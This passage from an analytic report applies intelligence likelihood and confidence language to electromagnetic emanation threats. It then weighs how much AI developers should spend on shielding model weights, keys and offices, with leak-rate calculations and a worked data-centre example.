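| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

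The examples of silence show why analysts should state confidence separately from likelihood. Silence about one operation with excellent detectors and an open government produced a belief of 0.11, and so did silence about 20 independent operations with poor detectors and a secretive government. An analyst would describe both results as "very unlikely". But the second result assumes the 20 operations are independent. If they share detectors and a censor, the belief goes back up to 0.29, which is only "unlikely". An analyst who could not check for independence should still write "very unlikely", but with lower confidence.

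The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We assess with high confidence that states probably read screens through walls" breaks the rule, since a reader can't tell whether "high" or "probably" gives the chance. A judgement about emanation collection could instead take two sentences:

At least one state has very likely collected compromising emanations from a foreign diplomatic building since 2020. Confidence in this judgement is moderate because it relies on leaked American documents from 2010 and earlier and on published experiments, with no direct evidence of a later operation.

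The high likelihood is reasonable because the claim covers any state and any embassy, the NSA was doing such work in 2010, and other countries can build the equipment. A claim that a particular state had read a particular embassy's screens last year would be much less likely.

Researchers at the National Intelligence University found that the directive's 2007 version left confidence levels undefined, so agencies used them inconsistently. The 2015 version lists what confidence may depend on but still doesn't define high, moderate or low. The reason given after "because" is therefore more useful than the label "moderate". ODNI also tells analysts to consider possible denial and deception when they describe their sources, and to name developments that would change a judgement. For the model judgement, finding a working receiver near an embassy would raise both the likelihood and the confidence.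 An official paper showing that NSA had closed its own programmes after 2010 would lower the likelihood only a little, because other states could have carried on.

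## What the evidence supports in the protection of AI model weights

Some state has very likely collected emanations from an embassy since 2020, but an AI developer can't design a data centre from that judgement alone. The developer also needs to know whether the same methods would work against model weights, and whether the money spent on defending against them would do more good elsewhere. Published security plans for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, differ widely on both questions.

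### What the security plans ask for

RAND (2024) defined the five security levels that later plans have built on. *Securing AI Model Weights* ranks them by the attacker each should stop:

| Level | Attacker | Measures against emanations |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Nothing specific |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Nothing specific |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Nothing specific |
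| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Advanced measures against side-channel attacks, such as added noise and time delays |

A side channel is any unintended by-product of a computation that reveals information about that computation, so the term includes emanations. The SL4 measures are mostly common sense. Machines that hold weights should not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window, or be near a thin wall with strangers on the other side.

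RAND interviewed 32 experts, who generally agreed that insiders were a serious danger but disagreed widely about side-channel attacks. According to RAND, many people think it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way because the files are so large and the channels so slow, but an attacker could still steal a key that unlocks the weights.

RAND's evidence on emanations is mostly history and laboratory work. It includes an experiment in which Daniel Genkin and colleagues used equipment costing $3,000 to extract decryption keys from outside a room. As evidence that states use such methods, RAND quotes a 1988 US Navy manual, according to which foreign governments "continually engage in attacks" of this kind. The Navy wanted its staff to take precautions, so this claim needs to be read with the same caution as Boak's lectures. RAND also describes the CIA listening to an Egyptian cipher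 machine through microphones in an office below the embassy. This resembles ENGULF, an operation that Wright attributed to MI5 and GCHQ and that used a microphone inside the cipher room. The CIA story could describe a separate operation or be a confused version of ENGULF, so anyone who wants to rely on it should first check RAND's source, a 2021 article by David Easter.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from March 2026, goes much further than SL4. It is designed to counter an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Every room with network access to protected models must have radio shielding and its own conditioned power supply. Machines that process the most sensitive models also need shielded racks, and even their encrypted traffic must run through hardened, alarmed conduit when it leaves the secure area.

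The draft cites NSA's 1992 test standard for its TEMPEST requirements, using a copy on a hobbyist website. That standard is a weak basis for designing a building, because NSA wrote it for testing individual pieces of equipment in a laboratory. NSA also barred contractors' staff from seeing the document unless they were US citizens with final clearances. The released text lacks the emission limits, so a developer who has only that text can't tell whether a machine would pass. The draft also draws on published US intelligence rules for building secure rooms, which are more useful to an architect. The draft doesn't specify which TEMPEST zone the rooms belong in or how much the racks must weaken a signal.

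The US government has said little in public about emanations from AI data centres. The White House's AI Action Plan demands new technical standards for high-security sites, according to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), describes 14 groups of threats and challenges, none devoted to emanations, and mentions side channels mainly as a risk on shared machines. The draft leaves buildings and physical infrastructure to another initiative, so the omission doesn't mean that NIST considers emanations unimportant. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, finds that current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls outside classified settings.

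Developers' commitments are less clear. In 2024 RAND wrote that voluntary policies such as those of Anthropic and OpenAI linked security to a model's risks but had not yet set out concrete security measures. The SL5 draft lists senior security staff from both companies in its acknowledgements but says that this doesn't imply endorsement, so the listing isn't evidence that either company has agreed to shield a building. A regulator could usefully ask each developer which attackers its current policy covers and whether it has measured what its machines emit.

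### From embassies to data centres

The old cases involved short, valuable texts and cipher keys, in buildings that usually stood on the collector's own territory. Some features of those cases carry over to data centres better than others:

| Feature | Embassy cases | AI data centre | How well the old evidence carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Messages and cipher keys | Weights, keys and passwords | Well for keys and passwords, poorly for weights |
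| Territory | Usually the collector's | Usually the developer's own country | Poorly, unless the site is abroad |
| Surroundings | City streets and neighbouring flats | A fenced site or a shared building | Depends on the site |
| Machines | A few, often used one at a time | Thousands running together | Poorly for single chips, well for office screens |
| Deliveries | Through the host's customs | From suppliers in many countries | Well |

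American defence rules reflect the advantage an intelligence service has on its own territory. According to STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), a military security checklist, TEMPEST considerations apply to all sites outside the continental United States but only to selected ones inside it. An American developer that rents computing capacity abroad is in a position more like an embassy's. RAND warns that protecting weights is significantly harder in a country whose intelligence services have a history of targeting organisations on their own soil.

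Running many machines together gives some protection because their signals overlap. NSA relied on this effect in 1953, when it allowed stations to run ten teleprinters at once instead of controlling a 200-foot zone. But Kuhn later read one screen in a building with well over a hundred other computers, so an operator can't count on crowding without measuring its effect.

The bugged typewriters are probably the most useful precedent, because the KGB apparently tampered with them on their way to the embassy. Guo and Tomlinson warn that states may similarly tamper with servers, accelerators and network equipment, which developers buy from around the world under great time pressure. The typewriter case is therefore stronger evidence for inspecting deliveries than for shielding walls.

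### How long a leak would take

The time needed to copy a file through a leak is its size in bits divided by the rate at which the collector recovers them. For a file of *S* bytes and a rate of *R* bits per second:

$$t=\frac{8S}{R}$$

| Target | Size | At 1 kilobit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 terabyte | About 250 years | About 93 days |
| Reduced weights | 100 gigabytes | About 25 years | About 9 days |
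| Encryption key | 256 bits | About a quarter of a second | About a quarter of a millisecond |

The middle row matters because a thief may not need the whole file. A model often still works well with each weight rounded to four bits, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND advises defenders to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size. Developers replace their best models within months, so 25 years is still far too long for a thief, but nine days is short enough.

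Which column is more realistic depends on the strength of the signal. A theorem by the mathematician Claude Shannon limits the rate *C* at which anyone can receive information over a noisy channel:

$$C=B\log_2\left(1+\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}\right)$$

Here *B* is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies that the receiver takes in. With a bandwidth of 100 megahertz, a rate of 1 kilobit per second requires a signal about 7 millionths as strong as the noise. A megabit per second requires a signal about 1,000 times stronger. In open space, a collector who could barely achieve the lower rate from 60 metres would have to come within about 2 metres to achieve the higher one.

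Real leaks are much slower than this limit, because a chip's stray signals aren't designed to transmit data efficiently. The *BarraCUDA* attack needed about six minutes of calculation for each weight, which is less than a tenth of a bit per second on one computer. More computers would speed up the calculation, but the collector would still need usable recordings.

An implant could be much faster. Wakabayashi and colleagues' retro-reflector handled data rates up to about 10 megabits per second, at which a terabyte would take about nine days. So the argument that weights are too large to steal is fairly strong for passive collection from working chips, but weak for a device hidden on a slow cable that carries unencrypted weights. Encrypting the traffic on that cable would protect the weights even if nobody found the device.

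### Why keys are the likelier target

A collector who recovered one bit of a 256-bit key every hour would have the whole key in 11 days. Keys change less often than most messages, and a single key may protect an entire model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, the devices that hold and use keys, describes TEMPEST attacks on such hardware.

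Stealing a key is still harder than the arithmetic suggests. The device may use the key only occasionally, and the collector has to be listening when it does. Laboratory attacks often combine recordings of many uses. Modern key hardware may also hide or randomise its calculations.

A key is also useless without the encrypted file. The attacker must still copy that file over a network, steal a disk or recruit somebody who can. Emanation collection would then be one step in a larger operation that defenders could stop at another step. If the developer regularly changes the key and re-encrypts the weights, an old key opens only old copies.

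Passwords are another short and valuable target, and an observer may recover them from keystrokes or a screen. However, a stolen password is of little use by itself if staff also need a physical security key and two people must approve any copying of the weights.

For SL4, RAND suggests hardware that limits total output to perhaps 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For a terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, or an average of about 13 kilobits per second. A leak that used the whole allowance would take 20 years to copy the full file, but only two years to copy a useful 100 gigabytes. The developer should therefore base the limit on the smallest amount that would be useful to a thief.

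The same calculation suggests that passive leakage of weights is a fairly low priority. A developer who accepts 13 kilobits per second through a monitored cable has little reason to spend heavily to prevent a leak of 1 kilobit per second from the chips, although the cable is easier to monitor, which is one reason to treat the two differently. This reasoning does not apply to keys, which are small enough to leak almost immediately under any practical rate limit.

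Encryption also leaves a gap, because ordinary chips have to decrypt weights before they can calculate with them, so the accelerator can still leak. Confidential computing, which isolates a calculation inside protected hardware, keeps the weights away from other software on the machine, but it doesn't necessarily stop an antenna from picking up the hardware's emanations. RAND says such hardware must also resist physical attacks, and the SL5 draft notes that the threat models for commercial products exclude such attacks.

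### Strict protection, or other defences first?

Supporters of strict protection point first to the consequences of a theft. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, data and engineering. A thief could remove the model's safeguards and distribute the result, and nobody could recall the copies.

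Shielding is also hard to add later, because it has to cover the walls, floor and ceiling without gaps, including where pipes and cables enter. The SL5 draft says that developers who want its long-lead measures by 2028 or 2029 must start now. Shielding also works against some methods the defender has never heard of, because it weakens the signals of implants and the beams aimed at retro-reflectors as well as accidental emissions. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, adds that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks and is difficult for outsiders to study because its designs are secret.

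Someone can accept all of this and still prefer to spend first on reducing the risks from insiders, networks and suppliers. High stakes are a reason to prevent every kind of theft, so the money should go where it prevents the most. One of RAND's experts said that isolated classified networks had about 300 unintended communication events a year. If a developer's network leaks that often, shielding the walls will do little to protect the weights. Boak also thought that foreign services had easier methods than collecting emanations. Many of the unknown methods may be digital, and radio shielding would not affect those.

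Supporters of shielding have a good reply to the argument from known cases, which is that victims may detect hackers and disloyal employees more often than they detect a receiver across the street. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also treats different kinds of attack as separate routes to the weights, so strong network security doesn't make up for poor shielding.

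Shielded walls don't protect model weights from an engineer who takes a bribe. If missing evidence were enough to justify a precaution, the developer would never finish adding precautions. Someone has to estimate how likely each attack is, even if only roughly.

The public evidence supports spending most of the money first on protection against threats from insiders, networks and suppliers. The building's design should still be decided early. RAND similarly advises completing the measures for one security level before paying for the next, but starting early on those that take years.

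A simple example shows how to make that early decision. Suppose that shielding costs 20 units during construction and 60 if the developer adds it later. For 2 units, the architect can leave space for it and limit the number of pipes and cables, which reduces the later cost to 30. If *p* is the probability that shielding will prove necessary, the expected costs are:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
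| Shield now | 20 |
| Prepare the building | 2 + 30*p* |
| Do nothing | 60*p* |

Preparing has the lowest expected loss if *p* is between about 7 and 60 per cent. This leaves out any harm before the developer adds the shielding. If that harm would average 150 units when shielding was necessary, shielding immediately has the lowest expected loss once *p* exceeds 10 per cent. The two sides may therefore disagree mainly about the size of the harm, and writing down their figures would show whether they do.

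### A decision for one imagined data centre

A hypothetical AI developer is planning a data centre on the edge of an American town. Its model weights take up a terabyte, and the machines that hold them will stand 100 metres from the fence. Another company will have equipment on the other side of a shared wall. The developer's researchers work in a rented office in the town centre, with their screens facing the street.

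The developer should begin by listing the assumptions behind the design and labelling each with the strongest claim that the public evidence supports. Fielding, use and yield need separate labels:

| Assumption | Public evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A collector at the fence can copy the weights | Hints about single weights at 1 metre, under favourable conditions | Not demonstrated |
| A collector behind the shared wall can learn the model's structure | Experiments on consumer cards at up to 6 metres | Demonstrated on similar hardware |
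| A collector behind the shared wall can recover a key | Laboratory attacks on ordinary computers | Demonstrated on other hardware |
| A state can read the office screens | NSA's equipment catalogue and list of targets | Fielded and used by 2010, yield unknown |
| A delivery may contain an implant | The Moscow typewriters | Fielded and used, yield hard to measure |

The labels already change the priorities. The best evidence of actual use concerns the office and the deliveries. The most expensive proposal, shielding the whole data hall, would protect against an attack that nobody has demonstrated in public.

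Next, the developer should measure what its own machines emit. Engineers can load a dummy model and dummy keys so they know what data to look for. They then record signals beside the machines, behind the shared wall, outside the building, at the fence, and on power cables and water pipes. If a recording varies with the known data, information is leaking.

Published experiments give only a rough idea of what to expect at the fence. When a signal is weak, the number of recordings an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the ratio of signal power to noise power, so in open space it rises with the square of the distance. *Kraken* used 2 million recordings at 1 metre to narrow down single weights. At 100 metres, the same antenna would need about 20 billion, which would take about 230 days to record at 1,000 a second. An antenna that collected 100 times as much signal would reduce this to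 a little over two days. The attacker would still need to know the inputs and most of the neighbouring weights, both of which were known in *Kraken*.

A test that finds no signal shows only that the engineers who ran it could not detect one with their equipment. The developer should therefore allow a margin for better equipment. If the signal disappears at 5 metres, a system 100 times more sensitive might pick it up at 50 metres. The developer should also repeat the test when new chips arrive.

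Suppose that in this case the engineers find traces of the dummy key behind the shared wall and on a power cable, but nothing outside the building. The developer can respond with measures that cost fairly little if it takes them before construction:

| Measure | Against passive interception | Against implants and retro-reflectors | Against insiders and hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put key hardware and weights in the middle of the building | Weakens the signal that escapes | Makes radio contact harder | Little effect |
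| Use optical fibre between rooms | Removes the cable's emissions | Removes a copper line to tap | Little effect |
| Filter the power supply | Weakens signals on the cable | May block an implant that uses the cable | No effect |
| Keep keys in dedicated hardware and change them regularly | Limits the value of a stolen key | Same | Same |
| Require two people to approve copying | Makes one stolen password insufficient | Same | Makes one disloyal employee insufficient |
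| X-ray a random sample of deliveries | No effect | May find an implant | May deter a dishonest supplier |

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) states that fibre-optic cables do not produce electromagnetic emanations, although the electronics at each end still can. Fibre is therefore a good choice for links between rooms, but it does not replace testing the machines.

The office deserves similar attention, because a glimpse of a screen there could reveal some of the know-how behind the models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND identifies 44 ways to steal such know-how and notes that it can't all be locked away as a single file. Moving the most sensitive work to an inner room would probably protect better against known methods of emanation collection than spending the same money on the data hall.

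Finally, the developer should write down in advance which findings would justify more expensive protection:

- If the dummy key still leaks beyond the developer's own rooms after these changes, the key hardware gets a small shielded room.
- If researchers recover unknown weights from a data centre accelerator at 10 metres, without knowing its inputs, the machines that hold the weights get shielded racks.
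- If anyone finds a receiver or an implant at an AI site, the developer searches its own buildings and reconsiders its estimate of *p*.
- If the developer moves the weights abroad or an unknown company takes over the neighbouring rooms, it repeats the whole assessment.

For now, this developer would prepare the hall for shielding but not install it. If a theft would do enough harm, the calculation above could still justify installing shielding from the start, and the developer would have to defend its estimate of that harm.

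### Using a classified briefing

Officials may know of attacks or methods that would change this decision, and a developer whose staff hold clearances should ask for a briefing. In New Zealand, for example, authorised personnel can apply to see the confidential standards on threats, countermeasures and laboratory tests listed in *Emanation Security Threat Assessments*, from the country's signals intelligence agency, GCSB. The procedure for a review can be public even when the threat information is secret, as in the U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001).

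The developer should finish its assessment from public evidence before the briefing, and then ask officials more specific questions than whether emanation collection is a threat. It should ask whether anyone has used a method against a similar site, at what distance, and which of the proposed measures would stop it. If an official says there is no known threat, the developer should ask how hard anyone has looked. If an official describes a threat, the developer should ask whether that means a laboratory result, working equipment or an actual operation. Officials can also be overcautious, and NSA's early specialists were promoting shielding.

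The briefing may change the plan in ways that the developer can't explain. The cleared staff can often ask officials for an unclassified recommendation that omits the reason, such as "put this equipment in an inner room", so that uncleared architects and builders can act on it. If even the recommendation is classified, the developer may need cleared contractors and separate drawings, and should consider their cost in its decision.

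The developer should keep the public assessment, and should separately record which decisions the briefing changed, who received the briefing and when someone will review it. This record may be classified. Without the record, a measure could remain in place for decades after the reason for it had disappeared, or a new security chief could remove it without knowing why it was there.

Outsiders can't check a claim that secret evidence justifies building a wall or leaving one out. They should give the claim some weight, because the people making it may have seen evidence the public has not, but less weight than they would give to evidence they could examine. A second reviewer with a clearance and no stake in the project could help by checking whether the briefing supports the decision. The SL5 draft would let a company's own security chief approve its secure rooms, and it asks whether that gives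 meaningful assurance compared with government approval. Self-approval would be especially weak for a decision based on classified information, because the public would have to trust both the secret evidence and the company's reading of it.
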